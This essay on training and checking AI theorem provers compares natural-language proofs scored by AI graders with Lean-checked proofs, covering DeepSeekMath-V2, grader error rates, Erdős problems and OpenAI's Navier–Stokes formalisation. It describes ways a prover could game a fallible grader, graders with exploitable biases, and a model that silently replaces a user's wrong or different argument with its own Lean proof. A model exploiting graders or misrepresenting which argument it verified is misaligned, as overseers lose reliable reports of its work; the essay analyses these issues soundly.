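A developer can avoid the burden of using Lean by training on natural-language proofs and accepting that the grader will sometimes be wrong. Systems that write natural-language proofs improved greatly in 2025, even though this approach should work badly on hard problems if exact feedback matters as much as its advocates think. That November, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of how it had trained such a system without a proof checker.

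### How DeepSeek trained a prover without Lean

Models trained with final-answer rewards often wrote faulty proofs and then labelled them valid. To address this, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, first trained a good grader and then used it to train the prover.

They collected 17,503 contest problems, had an existing DeepSeek model attempt them, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. They then trained a language model to grade proofs without a reference solution, by listing each proof's faults and predicting the mathematician's score. Its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the mathematician's.

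Under this reward, a grader that gives a bad proof 0 earns full marks even if it invented the faults it listed. So the team had mathematicians mark the grader's criticisms too, and trained a second grader to judge whether the faults were real and justified the score. They then multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's mark. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. However, the second grader measured that quality, and the first grader had been trained to get higher marks from it.

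The prover came next. For each problem it wrote a proof and an assessment of that proof, and its reward was

> 0.76 × (grader's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (mark for the self-assessment)

The self-assessment earned full marks only if it gave the same score as the grader and its criticisms held up. A worthless proof could still earn 0.24 out of 1 if the self-assessment scored it as worthless, but earned nothing if the self-assessment called it perfect. This rewards honest self-assessment as long as the grader is right. If the grader wrongly passes a flawed proof, a self-assessment that also calls it perfect can bring the total reward to 1, while one that points out the flaw leaves it at 0.76.

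As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, so the grader needed new training examples. To produce them, the team graded each new proof many times and had the second grader check every criticism. A proof got the lowest score if the second grader confirmed enough of the harshest criticisms, and a score of 1 if it confirmed no criticism at all. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human marking, and Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks. But if every grading misses a flaw, the flawed proof is labeled correct, and the next grader may learn to miss the same kind of flaw.

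The finished model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, where the best human score was 90. It also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the same number as Harmonic's Lean system, and four of six from China's 2024 olympiad. Mathematicians marked these proofs. All the problems were public before DeepSeek published its results, so the model may have seen some solutions in training.

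These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that a proof checker is indispensable, but they don't show that training on prose took less compute. The system also used many gradings to answer. For each of the hardest problems, it started with 64 proofs and graded each one 64 times. It then wrote up to 512 revised proofs per round, for up to 16 rounds, until one passed all 64 gradings. If every revision was also graded 64 times, a single problem could take more than half a million gradings, whereas a formal proof needs one run of the checker.

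OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's systems are less useful as evidence about training. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes OpenAI's 2025 olympiad model as experimental and general-purpose. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) explains that Google DeepMind's Aletheia drafts, verifies and revises its solutions in natural language, using an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think and a lot of computation when it answers. Neither description establishes which rewards were used to train the underlying model, since a model that answers in prose could have practised in Lean.

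### How often AI graders accept wrong proofs

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested seven general-purpose models as graders of university-level proofs. Five models, including one of the graders, had attempted 272 problems, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours marking the proofs, passing 67.7% of them. For each problem, the AI graders had a marking guide that experts had revised.

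*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested three cheap open models as graders, separately and as a panel, on 1,000 marked olympiad solutions. Grayzel gave the graders a correct solution for comparison. The table's error rates for this paper are calculated from its reported precision and recall, and two of the rejection rates for *QEDBENCH* from its pass rates.

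| Grader | Proofs | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro (Gonzalez and colleagues) | University | 38.0% | about 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (Gonzalez and colleagues) | University | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Gonzalez and colleagues) | University | 74.8% | about 2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (Grayzel) | Olympiad, with reference solution | 10% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (Grayzel) | Olympiad, with reference solution | 18% | 11% |
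| Gemma-4-31B (Grayzel) | Olympiad, with reference solution | 28% | 5% |
| All three of Grayzel's models must accept | Olympiad, with reference solution | 7% | 22% |

Comparing the two groups of rows doesn't show progress, because the proofs, the pass marks and the help given to the graders all differed. The reference solution probably mattered a lot. In Grayzel's tests, the best cheap models agreed with human markers about as often as Claude Opus 4.7 did, at as little as a hundredth of the cost. He reports that *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found cheap models about 10% less accurate than the leading ones when there was no reference solution, as is the case with open problems.

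Even graders with the lower error rates need many more attempts than a proof checker when correct proofs are rare. By the earlier formula, a grader with GPT-5.2 Pro's error rates needs about 84 times as many to measure a 1% success rate equally well, and Grayzel's unanimous panel needs about 14 times as many. At a 50% success rate, GPT-5.2 Pro needs only about three times as many, which may partly explain why training on contest problems worked for DeepSeek.

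Using several graders helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. Grayzel's three models accepted about 10%, 18% and 28% of the wrong proofs. With independent mistakes, all three would accept the same wrong proof about 0.5% of the time, or 3 times in his sample of 659, but they did so 45 times. Some of those proofs may have fallen just short of the human pass mark, but the models evidently make many of the same mistakes. Sixty-four gradings by one model, as in DeepSeek's search, are likely to have even more mistakes in common.

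Some grading errors also follow patterns that a prover could exploit. Gonzalez and colleagues found that Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max gave slightly higher marks to proofs with denser mathematical typesetting, though GPT-5.2 Pro did not. Graders were too generous in combinatorics, and some were too harsh in complex analysis, where experts let routine steps pass without comment. Giving GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter marking guide barely changed its agreement with experts. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that better graders will need further training, which DeepSeek gave its grader, rather than longer instructions.

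Human marks are not exact either. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) reports that graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed on the quality of students' solutions 87% of the time. An AI grader agreed with the two groups only 67% and 63% of the time. When it disagreed, it was usually harsher, requiring students to spell out steps that the course allowed them to skip.

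There is less evidence about research-level proofs. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes an AI agent that checks a proof one step at a time. In nine runs out of ten, the agent rejected an Aletheia proof that contained a well-hidden fatal error. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one proof.

### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

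A larger trial used open problems left by Paul Erdős, a prolific twentieth-century mathematician, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran Aletheia on all 700 that the site listed as open in December 2025. Aletheia's own natural-language verifier passed 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians could give a definite verdict on 200 of them:

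- 137 were fundamentally flawed.
- 50 were technically correct but answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one.
- 13 correctly addressed the intended problem.

Of the answers that passed the verifier and that people could judge, 68.5% were mathematically wrong. This is not a false-acceptance rate like those in the table, because calculating one requires knowing how many wrong answers the verifier rejected, including any drafts that Aletheia discarded. Reviewers, most of them not specialists, did the first round of marking quickly, so they may have missed some correct answers.

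The figure of 13 out of 700 overstates Aletheia's success rate at proving new theorems, because only five of the 13 results appeared to be new. In five other cases, Aletheia had found a published solution. In the remaining three, it found its own solution, but people later discovered an earlier one. Three of the five apparently new results settled only part of a problem, and Feng and colleagues thought that none of the five would make a research paper by itself.

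A proof checker would have caught the 137 flawed answers, nearly three-quarters of the 187 unusable ones. It would not have caught the other 50 if the Lean statements had contained the same misreadings. For Problem 75, even a perfect translation into Lean would have failed, because Erdős misstated the problem in the paper it came from. Feng and colleagues add that checking the literature and the intended meaning, which formal verification doesn't help with, took them longer than checking the mathematics.

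Requiring formal output might also have lost them some of the 13 answers. They point out that Lean covers only a tiny part of the research literature, which limits the results a system can build on. Five of the 13 answers were solutions found in the published literature, and formalising each would have meant translating the paper and possibly the work it relied on.

### Does skill in one format carry over to the other?

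A developer can train a model in both Lean and prose. Training in Lean might make the model better at proofs in general, including those it writes in prose. Suppose one unit of Lean training improves a model's prose proofs as much as *t* units of prose training would. A developer who uses 20 of 100 training units for Lean and the rest for prose then gets the equivalent of 80 + 20*t* units of prose training.

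With no transfer, *t* is 0 and the total is 80, so Lean training does nothing for prose. If *t* is 0.75, the total is 95, and the developer gets a Lean prover while giving up the equivalent of 5 units of prose training. If *t* is above 1, Lean training is worth doing even at a company that only delivers prose. This would be the strongest form of the boost argument, and it would make a formal requirement much easier to meet, since companies would already have done most of the training. Transfer could also be negative. Asperti and colleagues note that further training on examples of one task, such as Lean proofs, sometimes suppresses reasoning habits a model already had.

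Two DeepSeek models offer a rough test of transfer because they share a base model. DeepSeek-R1 learned largely from questions with checkable final answers, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 from Lean. On the graduate algebra problems of FATE-H, each model beat the other in the format closer to its training (prose for DeepSeek-R1, Lean for DeepSeek-Prover-V2), as we would expect if skill transfers weakly between formats. But the models also trained on different problems and probably with different amounts of compute. Without a score for the base model, we also can't tell whether Lean training raised, lowered or didn't change DeepSeek-Prover-V2's prose score.

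Gonzalez and colleagues had experts mark proofs from five models, one of which was also DeepSeek-Prover-V2. It passed on 9.1% of the combinatorics problems, while Gemini 3.0 Pro passed on 72.7%. This is even weaker evidence about transfer, because the two models have almost nothing in common.

In the other direction, Shao and colleagues expect progress in natural-language proof to help formal proof significantly. They argue that recent Lean provers find many more proofs on the same budget because the prose reasoning behind them has improved, even though nobody trained that reasoning specifically for proofs. This is plausible, but DeepSeek's results are all for prose, so they don't test it. GLM-5.1's near-total failure at formal proofs in analysis showed that good prose reasoning is not enough without some practice in Lean.

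In the project described in *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026), Gemini Deep Think produced a proof of a result in plasma physics, and Anthropic's Claude Code turned it into about 10,000 lines of Lean. The paper concludes that finding proofs and formalising them are different skills. But Claude's own mathematical reasoning was often good enough for decisions along the way, so using two models may have been more convenient than necessary.

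Lean could also help train graders of natural-language proofs by supplying labeled examples. Asperti and colleagues suggest training a model to predict whether a formal proof attempt will succeed, as a stand-in that uses less compute than the proof assistant. One could try something similar with natural-language proofs by translating each one into Lean and labeling it according to whether Lean accepts the translation. An accepted translation would be good evidence that the original proof was correct, provided the translator had not fixed a mistake in it.

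A rejected translation would be much weaker evidence about the prose argument. None of DeepSeek-R1's Lean proofs on FATE-H passed, so this method would have labelled all the model's correct prose arguments there as wrong in the grader's training data. The labels should be far better now that the best models can formalise nearly every problem of that kind. Developers could also collect reliable examples of errors by asking a prover to disprove individual steps, since a formal disproof shows that the step is false as translated.

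### An experiment that would decide the matter

A controlled experiment would start with three copies of one base model and a few thousand training problems, each with a prose statement and a faithful Lean one. The copies would train as follows:

| Copy | Writes | Source of reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | Natural-language proofs | AI grader |
| B | Lean proofs | Proof checker |
| C | Lean proofs | AI grader that reads the Lean but can't run it |

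Comparing A with B shows which method gets more from the same amount of computing, and copy C helps explain why. B and C differ only in the source of the reward, so the gap between them measures the value of exact feedback. A and C differ mainly in format, but the AI grader may be better at reading one format than the other, so the experimenters would have to measure its error rates in both.

The budget has to include all the computing used, which means training and running the grader for A and C, running the checker for B, and translating the problems for both Lean copies. Expert marking and the review of Lean statements take human time, so it would be clearer to report those hours separately than to invent a rate for converting them to compute.

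After training, all three copies and the original base model would attempt new problems in both formats. Copy A would do badly in Lean for lack of practice. The experimenters could then give every model the same brief training in both formats and test them again, to separate Copy A's mathematical ability from its familiarity with Lean. Experts would mark the prose proofs without knowing which model had written them.

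Marking the proofs would take a lot of work but would be feasible. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a difference of ten percentage points takes about 400 problems per model, so one round with four models would produce 1,600 prose proofs. Gonzalez and colleagues marked just over 1,300 proofs in about 1,000 hours. At that rate, marking 1,600 would take about 1,200 hours. Detecting a difference of five points would take four times as many proofs.

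If B wrote better prose proofs than A, training in Lean would be a boost even for a company that never delivers a formal proof. If B beat C but lost to A in both formats, exact feedback would help, but not enough to make up for the disadvantage of working in Lean. If B and C performed equally well, the checker's exactness would not matter, and any difference from A would probably come from the format.

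The training problems should range from ones the base model usually solves to ones it almost never does. If the argument for exact feedback is right, B's lead over C should be largest on problems where correct proofs are rare but not absent, and smallest where the model already usually succeeds. An equally large lead on easy problems would suggest that something other than the grader's mistakes was limiting C's performance.

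## Using the proof checker while searching for a proof

A proof checker is also useful after training. The model can attempt a hard theorem hundreds of times, run each attempt through Lean, repair the ones that nearly work and keep every lemma that Lean accepts. Current formal provers depend heavily on this kind of search, which doesn't change the model itself.

### Finding the right attempt

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. The chance that 300 attempts all fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so there is about a 95% chance that at least one is right. If one is, a checker will find it. The system can also stop as soon as Lean accepts a proof, so it makes only about 95 attempts on average.

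Now suppose the 300 attempts are in prose and go to the grader from the training example, which accepts 95% of right proofs and 5% of wrong ones. On average, it accepts 2.85 right proofs and 14.85 wrong ones, so 16% of the roughly 18 accepted proofs are right. These very probably include a right proof, but someone still has to find it. If the grader's mistakes were independent each time, a second grading would raise the share of right proofs to 78%, and a third to 99%. Extra gradings help less in practice because real graders tend to share their mistakes, as Grayzel's three models did.

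More attempts don't help much if the model has almost no chance of success, because the checker can only pick out a correct proof if the model writes one. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *FormalMATH*, gave an open prover called STP 3,200 attempts per problem instead of 32, and its score rose only from 48.6% to 53.2%. With a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, 3,200 attempts would have solved about 96% of the remaining problems, so STP's chance on most of them must have been lower. The test set exaggerates the plateau, because a similar prover had already failed to solve about half of its problems.

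### Repairing a failed proof

When a proof attempt fails because of an invalid tactic, Lean's error identifies that tactic, as Jana, Kale and colleagues (2025) explain in *PROOFBRIDGE*. The model can then rewrite that step and keep the rest of the proof.

Some proof checker errors are more useful to an agent than others. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) describes adding a better memory and search tools to an agent that already received Lean's feedback. Naming errors fell by 53% and syntax errors by 26%, while the number of unsolved goals hardly changed. Lean reports an unsolved goal only when the surrounding code is mostly correct, and the message contains the exact claim that still needs a proof. With fewer naming and syntax errors to fix, the improved agent spent more of its time on mathematics.

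The clearest test of removing the checker comes from Meta. Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *AutoformBench*, collected 341 tasks from 24 advanced mathematical sources, mostly university course materials. Experts wrote the Lean statements, and the models had to supply the proofs, along with any lemmas and definitions they needed. The models could check their work by running snippets of Lean or by compiling the whole project. On a panel of 72 tasks, the team took these tools away:

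| Lean tools available | Solved by GPT-5.6 Sol | Solved by Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Both (three runs) | 43, 44, 43 | 38, 36, 38 |
| Compilation only | 45 | 36 |
| Snippets only | 39 | 24 |
| Neither | 4 | 1 |

Without either tool, both models lost more than 90% of their successes, even though they still had a budget of $200 per task and could search mathlib.

This very large effect shows that a model that has to write Lean needs to be able to run it. That helps explain the near-zero scores on FATE and MA-ProofBench, where models couldn't run it. The test doesn't show that a checker makes a model better at mathematics. Every run had to end in Lean, where one wrong name makes the proof fail, so many of the failed proofs may have been sound arguments with slips that would never arise in prose.

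The details of the error messages seem to matter much less than having the checker at all. *VERITAS* (2026) reports an experiment that hid rejected attempts and their errors from the model proposing the next steps. The system had solved about 200 theorems with each of two models, and with this information hidden it solved four fewer with one and five fewer with the other. *RAIN* (2026) describes a similar test on software proofs in Rocq, another proof assistant. Without two modules that collected extra information about errors, the share of problems solved within ten attempts fell from 95% to 92%. In both tests, the checker still ran and the search could still use its verdicts.

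*OProver* (2026) reports a bigger loss from removing feedback, with the score on the ProofNet textbook exercises falling from 31.9% to 22.4%. But the version without feedback also stopped after its first round of 32 attempts, so part of the loss may come from having fewer tries.

### Splitting a theorem into lemmas

Repair works best on a proof that is nearly right, and a long proof rarely is at first. Lean offers a way to check the plan before anyone has carried it out:

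```lean
import Mathlib

lemma step1 (n : ℕ) : Even (n * (n + 1)) := by sorry

lemma step2 (n : ℕ) : n ^ 2 + n = n * (n + 1) := by sorry

theorem square_plus_self_even (n : ℕ) : Even (n ^ 2 + n) := by
  rw [step2]
  exact step1 n
```

Lean accepts this file with a warning that the two lemmas are unproved. It has checked that the theorem follows from them, so the system can work on each lemma separately. *Seed-Prover* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteDance's earlier prover, which was built around proofs of this kind. The paper points out that it is always clear which lemmas are left to prove, and that the system can combine lemmas from different attempts.

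A plan can pass this check and still fail because one of its lemmas is false. If the first lemma had claimed that every natural number is even, the theorem would still have followed from it, even though the lemma is false for *n* = 1. It is therefore worth trying to disprove lemmas as well as prove them.

Strong general models now break proofs into smaller parts without a special workflow. GPT-6 Astra solved 281 of the *AutoformBench* tasks, and Arnal and colleagues found that 93% of those solutions used extra lemmas. About 94% of the proof code was in such supporting material.

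*MathCoPilot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a mathematician and AI agents work on such a plan together. Of twelve problems that GPT-5.4 had failed to solve, the system solved nine on its first pass and a tenth after splitting the remaining work into smaller lemmas.

In that tenth success, MathCoPilot proved a different theorem from the one posed. The original problem gave −0.10*e*^(3.98*x*)/*x* as an approximation to an integral for large *x*. The coefficient of *x* in the exponent is closer to 3.9807, so the ratio of the integral to this expression grows without limit instead of approaching 1. MathCoPilot proved the exact formula and showed separately that the rounded numbers were close to the true ones. This is better mathematics, but under a formal requirement a person would have to decide whether it answered the original question.

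### How Seed-Prover 1.5 works

Most leading formal provers combine these methods. Harmonic's Aristotle, for example, adds a trained proof-search model to its prose reasoning, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). ByteDance has described its own process in more detail, in *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025). The system uses three models, one to write prose proofs, one to write Lean sketches and one to prove lemmas in Lean. Given a Lean statement, it works as follows:

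1. The prose model writes a natural-language proof, arranged as a series of lemmas.
2. The sketch model turns this into a Lean file like the one above, with the lemmas unproved.
3. The Lean prover tries to prove or disprove each lemma. It can run Lean, search mathlib and do calculations in Python, with up to 28 such calls in each run. When Lean rejects a proof, the prover reads the error and tries again. Once Lean accepts a lemma, the prover can use it without writing it out again.
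4. If the prover disproves a lemma, the sketch model revises the plan. If it can neither prove nor disprove the lemma, the system returns to step 1 and treats that lemma as a new theorem.
5. When every lemma has a proof, the main proof is complete too.

The system can split lemmas into smaller lemmas, up to four levels deep. If that isn't enough, it starts again from the top, keeping the lemmas it has already proved.

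Even this system relied partly on a fallible grader. While training the sketch model, ByteDance's team used the prose model to reject sketches with false lemmas, because this took less compute than disproving the lemmas in Lean.

The Lean prover alone solved 359 of 660 Putnam problems, and the full process solved 580, though with a different budget. The team acknowledges that formal proof had imposed "a heavy performance tax" and claims only to have narrowed the gap with prose proofs, although it could have presented the result as a boost.

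By late 2026, such an elaborate design seemed less necessary. In tests by Arnal and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 solved 211 of 341 tasks as a single model with a simple set of tools, and 218 with Claude Code, a general coding agent. In the *VERITAS* experiments, removing any one of several specialised components changed the number of theorems solved by at most two.

Searching with a proof checker takes a lot of computing, which counts against the formal system when both approaches are given the same amount. Seed-Prover 1.5 used up to ten days on an Nvidia H20 chip for each Putnam problem, and the number of problems it solved grew roughly with the logarithm of the computing used. But searching in prose takes a lot of computing too, and DeepSeek's search may have involved half a million gradings for one problem. A checker also makes the extra attempts more useful, because nobody has to sort the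 right proofs from the wrong ones afterwards.

### Does it help to write the proof in prose first?

Seed-Prover 1.5 and several other systems begin with a prose proof. Zhang and colleagues found that having models write their own prose proof first raised success in Lean by 14 to 19 percentage points. Yu and colleagues concluded that natural-language guidance could lower success, but they gave the models a ready-made solution, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

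| Test | Model | No prose | Model's own reasoning | Supplied prose proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MathCoPilot*, 21 problems | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.0% | 33.3% | – |
| *MathCoPilot*, 21 problems | GPT-5.4 | 14.3% | 28.6% | – |
| *MathCoPilot*, 21 problems | Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 33.3% | – |
| *FormalMATH*, 425 problems | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, before reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 50.6% | 49.2% |
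| *FormalMATH*, 425 problems | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, after reinforcement learning | 49.8% | 51.7% | 51.2% |
| *AutoformBench*, 341 tasks | Claude Opus 5 | – | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| *AutoformBench*, 341 tasks | Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 39.0% | 39.9% |

Models did better with their own reasoning than with none in every study that compared the two. Supplying a proof made little further difference in either direction. Yu and colleagues found a drop of about six problems for one model and two for the other, but even a supplied proof was better than no prose at all.

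The large gains in *MathCoPilot* amount to only three, three and four extra problems solved. Six of those ten extra successes were in differentiation, which had only three problems in the test. Claude Opus 4.7 also returned an empty proof three times when working without prose, and these failures may reflect a problem with its output more than the lack of a plan. The number of attempts could explain why the gains in *FormalMATH* were smaller. Zhang and colleagues recorded one attempt per problem with each method, while the *FormalMATH* scores allow 3,200, which gives a model without a plan many chances to find a proof by luck.

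Yu and colleagues suggest that supplied solutions leave out details that Lean needs. Their example is a proof that no integers satisfy *x*³ + *y*⁴ = 7. The supplied solution considers remainders after division by 7, and the model failed when it followed this approach. It succeeded when it reasoned on its own and used 13 instead. But the supplied argument is wrong. If *x* and *y* are both multiples of 7, the two sides of the equation have the same remainder, so there is no contradiction. Lean correctly rejected the proof, and this example is weak evidence about whether correct prose helps.

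The textbook proofs in *AutoformBench* are a better test of that. Claude Opus 5 solved 204 tasks with them and 200 without, and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 136 with them and 133 without. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. In some runs, the way the textbook divided up the proof helped. In others, the model did better without the textbook because it found a shorter argument that was easier to write in Lean.

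## Proofs found in prose and formalised afterwards

*AutoformBench* gave the models textbook proofs to write in Lean, so they did not have to find the arguments themselves. An AI system can also search for its own proof in prose and then formalise what it finds. Requiring formal output then adds only the work of formalising.

### What the last step used to cost

In 2005 the Dutch computer scientists Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated that formalising a page of an undergraduate textbook took about a week. Research proofs were harder, and Hales needed eleven years to formalise his proof of the Kepler conjecture. Most mathematicians never formalised anything because it took so long.

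OpenAI's September 2026 written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations is more than 120 pages long. At a week per page, one person would need well over two years to formalise it. But a blog post, *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), estimates 132,800 person-hours, or about 66 years of full-time work. Research papers are denser than textbooks and rely on earlier results that may also need formalising.

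A commenter on the post guessed, without giving a source, that OpenAI had spent $1 million or $2 million on computing for the Lean version, which would buy about 10,000 hours of a mathematician's time. If both guesses are even roughly right, the AI did the work for less than a tenth of what people would have cost.

### 88 hours of search, 17 hours of Lean

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that the company's AI system had found a fluid whose speed does grow without limit in a finite time. A smooth outside force sets the fluid moving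 from rest, and a vortex forms that shrinks as it speeds up, while its energy stays finite.

OpenAI launched its agents on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. The agents ran on an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra. On Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that fluids stay smooth and others tried to find a blow-up. Nearly 100 agents settled a similar question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them that solution to build on. The group that succeeded on Navier–Stokes ran about 10,000 agents at once and finished about 88 hours after the first launch. By then, the agents had written roughly 130 billion tokens on the problem. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

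The Lean check added about 19% to the elapsed time, which is the right measure for a company racing to publish. OpenAI accepted the delay even though it thought it had rivals. It contacted Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, the mathematicians behind the rumour, only after the check had finished.

OpenAI hasn't said how many agents or tokens went into the Lean version, so the 19% can't be read as a share of computing. At the same cost per agent, formalisation would have added about 2% to the cost of the discovery if GPT-6 Astra ran a tenth as many agents as the search did, and would have cost nearly twice as much as the discovery if it ran ten times as many. The two stages also used different models, which probably cost different amounts to run.

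Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result when OpenAI announced it. The Clay institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried", according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Its rules require a proof to have been in print for at least two years and to be generally accepted by mathematicians, so a Lean proof doesn't shorten the wait for the prize, which OpenAI has no plans to claim.

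The prize rules allow an outside force, but many mathematicians also want to know what happens without one. Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper on 20 November claiming a blow-up without an outside force too. They left out a file of numerical data that a key step depends on, so nobody outside the team could fully check the claim then.

### The October manuscripts

OpenAI had followed the same order in August 2026. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes ten results from an early version of GPT-6 Astra. The model found the arguments, using about $2,000 worth of tokens in total. People wrote them up with its help, and the model then formalised all of them.

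Two months later, OpenAI was producing results faster than they were being formalised. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, after posing about 4,000 problems to its internal model. According to Techno-Science, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. If each family has one main result, about 156 main results had a formal proof and 216 did not.

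OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists the changes, which included repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer hypotheses and an updated citation.

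Neither Techno-Science nor Infobae reports whether any of these seventeen manuscripts had a Lean proof. The three that OpenAI withdrew probably had none, because a formal proof of the main theorem would have given OpenAI a good reason to repair the text instead of withdrawing it.

Even so, the withdrawals are weak evidence for the value of Lean. They come from a single mistake, and more than half of the main results had no formal proof, so a mistake in a result chosen at random would more likely than not have been in one of those. Some of the fourteen revisions may well concern formalised results, since formalising a proof can reveal that the prose version left out a hypothesis.

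The repository held 719 manuscripts after the withdrawals. A later report by Infobae still puts the formalised share at about 42%, though it may be repeating the October figure. OpenAI has promised to add more formal proofs. It keeps the earlier versions of corrected manuscripts public, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

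Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he thinks some proofs contain errors that may be serious. He worries most about the results without Lean proofs. Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. He thought only seven were relevant, and only one was formally verified. The sample is small, but it suggests that the formal proofs are unevenly spread across fields.

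If OpenAI had required formal proofs, 58% of its main results would not have counted in October. This figure overstates the loss of correct mathematics, because some of the excluded proofs are presumably wrong. It may also include many results that nobody had yet tried to formalise, which would count later with little extra work.

Formalisation was a small addition to the Navier–Stokes project but is missing from most of the October results. Part of the reason may be how long formalisation takes relative to the search for a proof. To illustrate with invented numbers, formalisation that takes ten hours of computing would add 1% to a 1,000-hour search but 333% to a three-hour search.

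The average October result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. That figure probably understates the time needed for discovery. If each of the 4,000 problems took three hours and 372 of them led to results, each result took about 32 hours. The ten hours of formalising would then add about 31%. The capability tax could still be largest, as a share of the budget, for the results that are easiest to find.

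### A wrong argument with a correct Lean proof

Even where a Lean proof exists, it may not confirm the argument in the manuscript. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) demonstrates this with school algebra. The theorem is that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The paper's deliberately wrong proof factors the cubic as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and claims that both factors are non-negative. But at *x* = 0 the cubic equals 1 and this product equals −1. The correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1).

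They gave the wrong proof to GPT-6 Astra and asked it to write that argument in Lean, in a form that would compile. It returned a correct proof based on the correct factorisation. A Lean proof of this kind can be very short:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem cubic_nonneg (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x ^ 3 - x ^ 2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x ^ 3 - x ^ 2 - x + 1 = (x - 1) ^ 2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
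  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg (x - 1)) (by linarith)
```

The theorem is true and this proof is sound. But someone who had submitted the wrong argument and checked only whether Lean accepted the proof would conclude that their argument was right.

The usual procedure allows a formal proof to depart from the prose proof it is based on. The system writes a Lean proof, runs it, and revises it until Lean accepts it, but the proof checker never compares the code with the prose. If the prose argument is wrong, the system can finish only by departing from it, so a strong prover will silently repair mistakes that a weak one would have exposed by failing.

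The system can also replace a sound argument with a different one. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a correct proof about symmetric matrices that began by changing to a more convenient basis. Its Lean version skipped the change of basis and calculated with the original matrix. This proof was shorter and equally valid, but it left the user's argument unchecked.

### Four derivatives in the paper, five in Lean

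Bastounis and colleagues found the same thing in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Lemma 8.6 of the paper concerns an equation in which a known function *F* is the rate of change of an unknown function *φ* in a fixed direction. The lemma bounds the solution *φ* in terms of *F*. Write S(*r*, *F*) for the largest value that *F*, or any of its derivatives up to order *r*, reaches in size. Then the two versions are:

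> Paper: S(*m*, *φ*) ≤ *C* × S(*m* + 4, *F*)
>
> Lean: S(*m*, *φ*) ≤ *K* × S(*m* + 5, *F*)

Here *C* and *K* are constants that may depend on *m* but not on *F*. To control *m* derivatives of the solution, the paper's bound uses four more derivatives of *F* and the Lean bound uses five more, which makes the Lean bound weaker. Each derivative of a wave multiplies its size by the frequency, so for a wave with frequency 1,000 the Lean bound is about 1,000 times looser, ignoring the constants.

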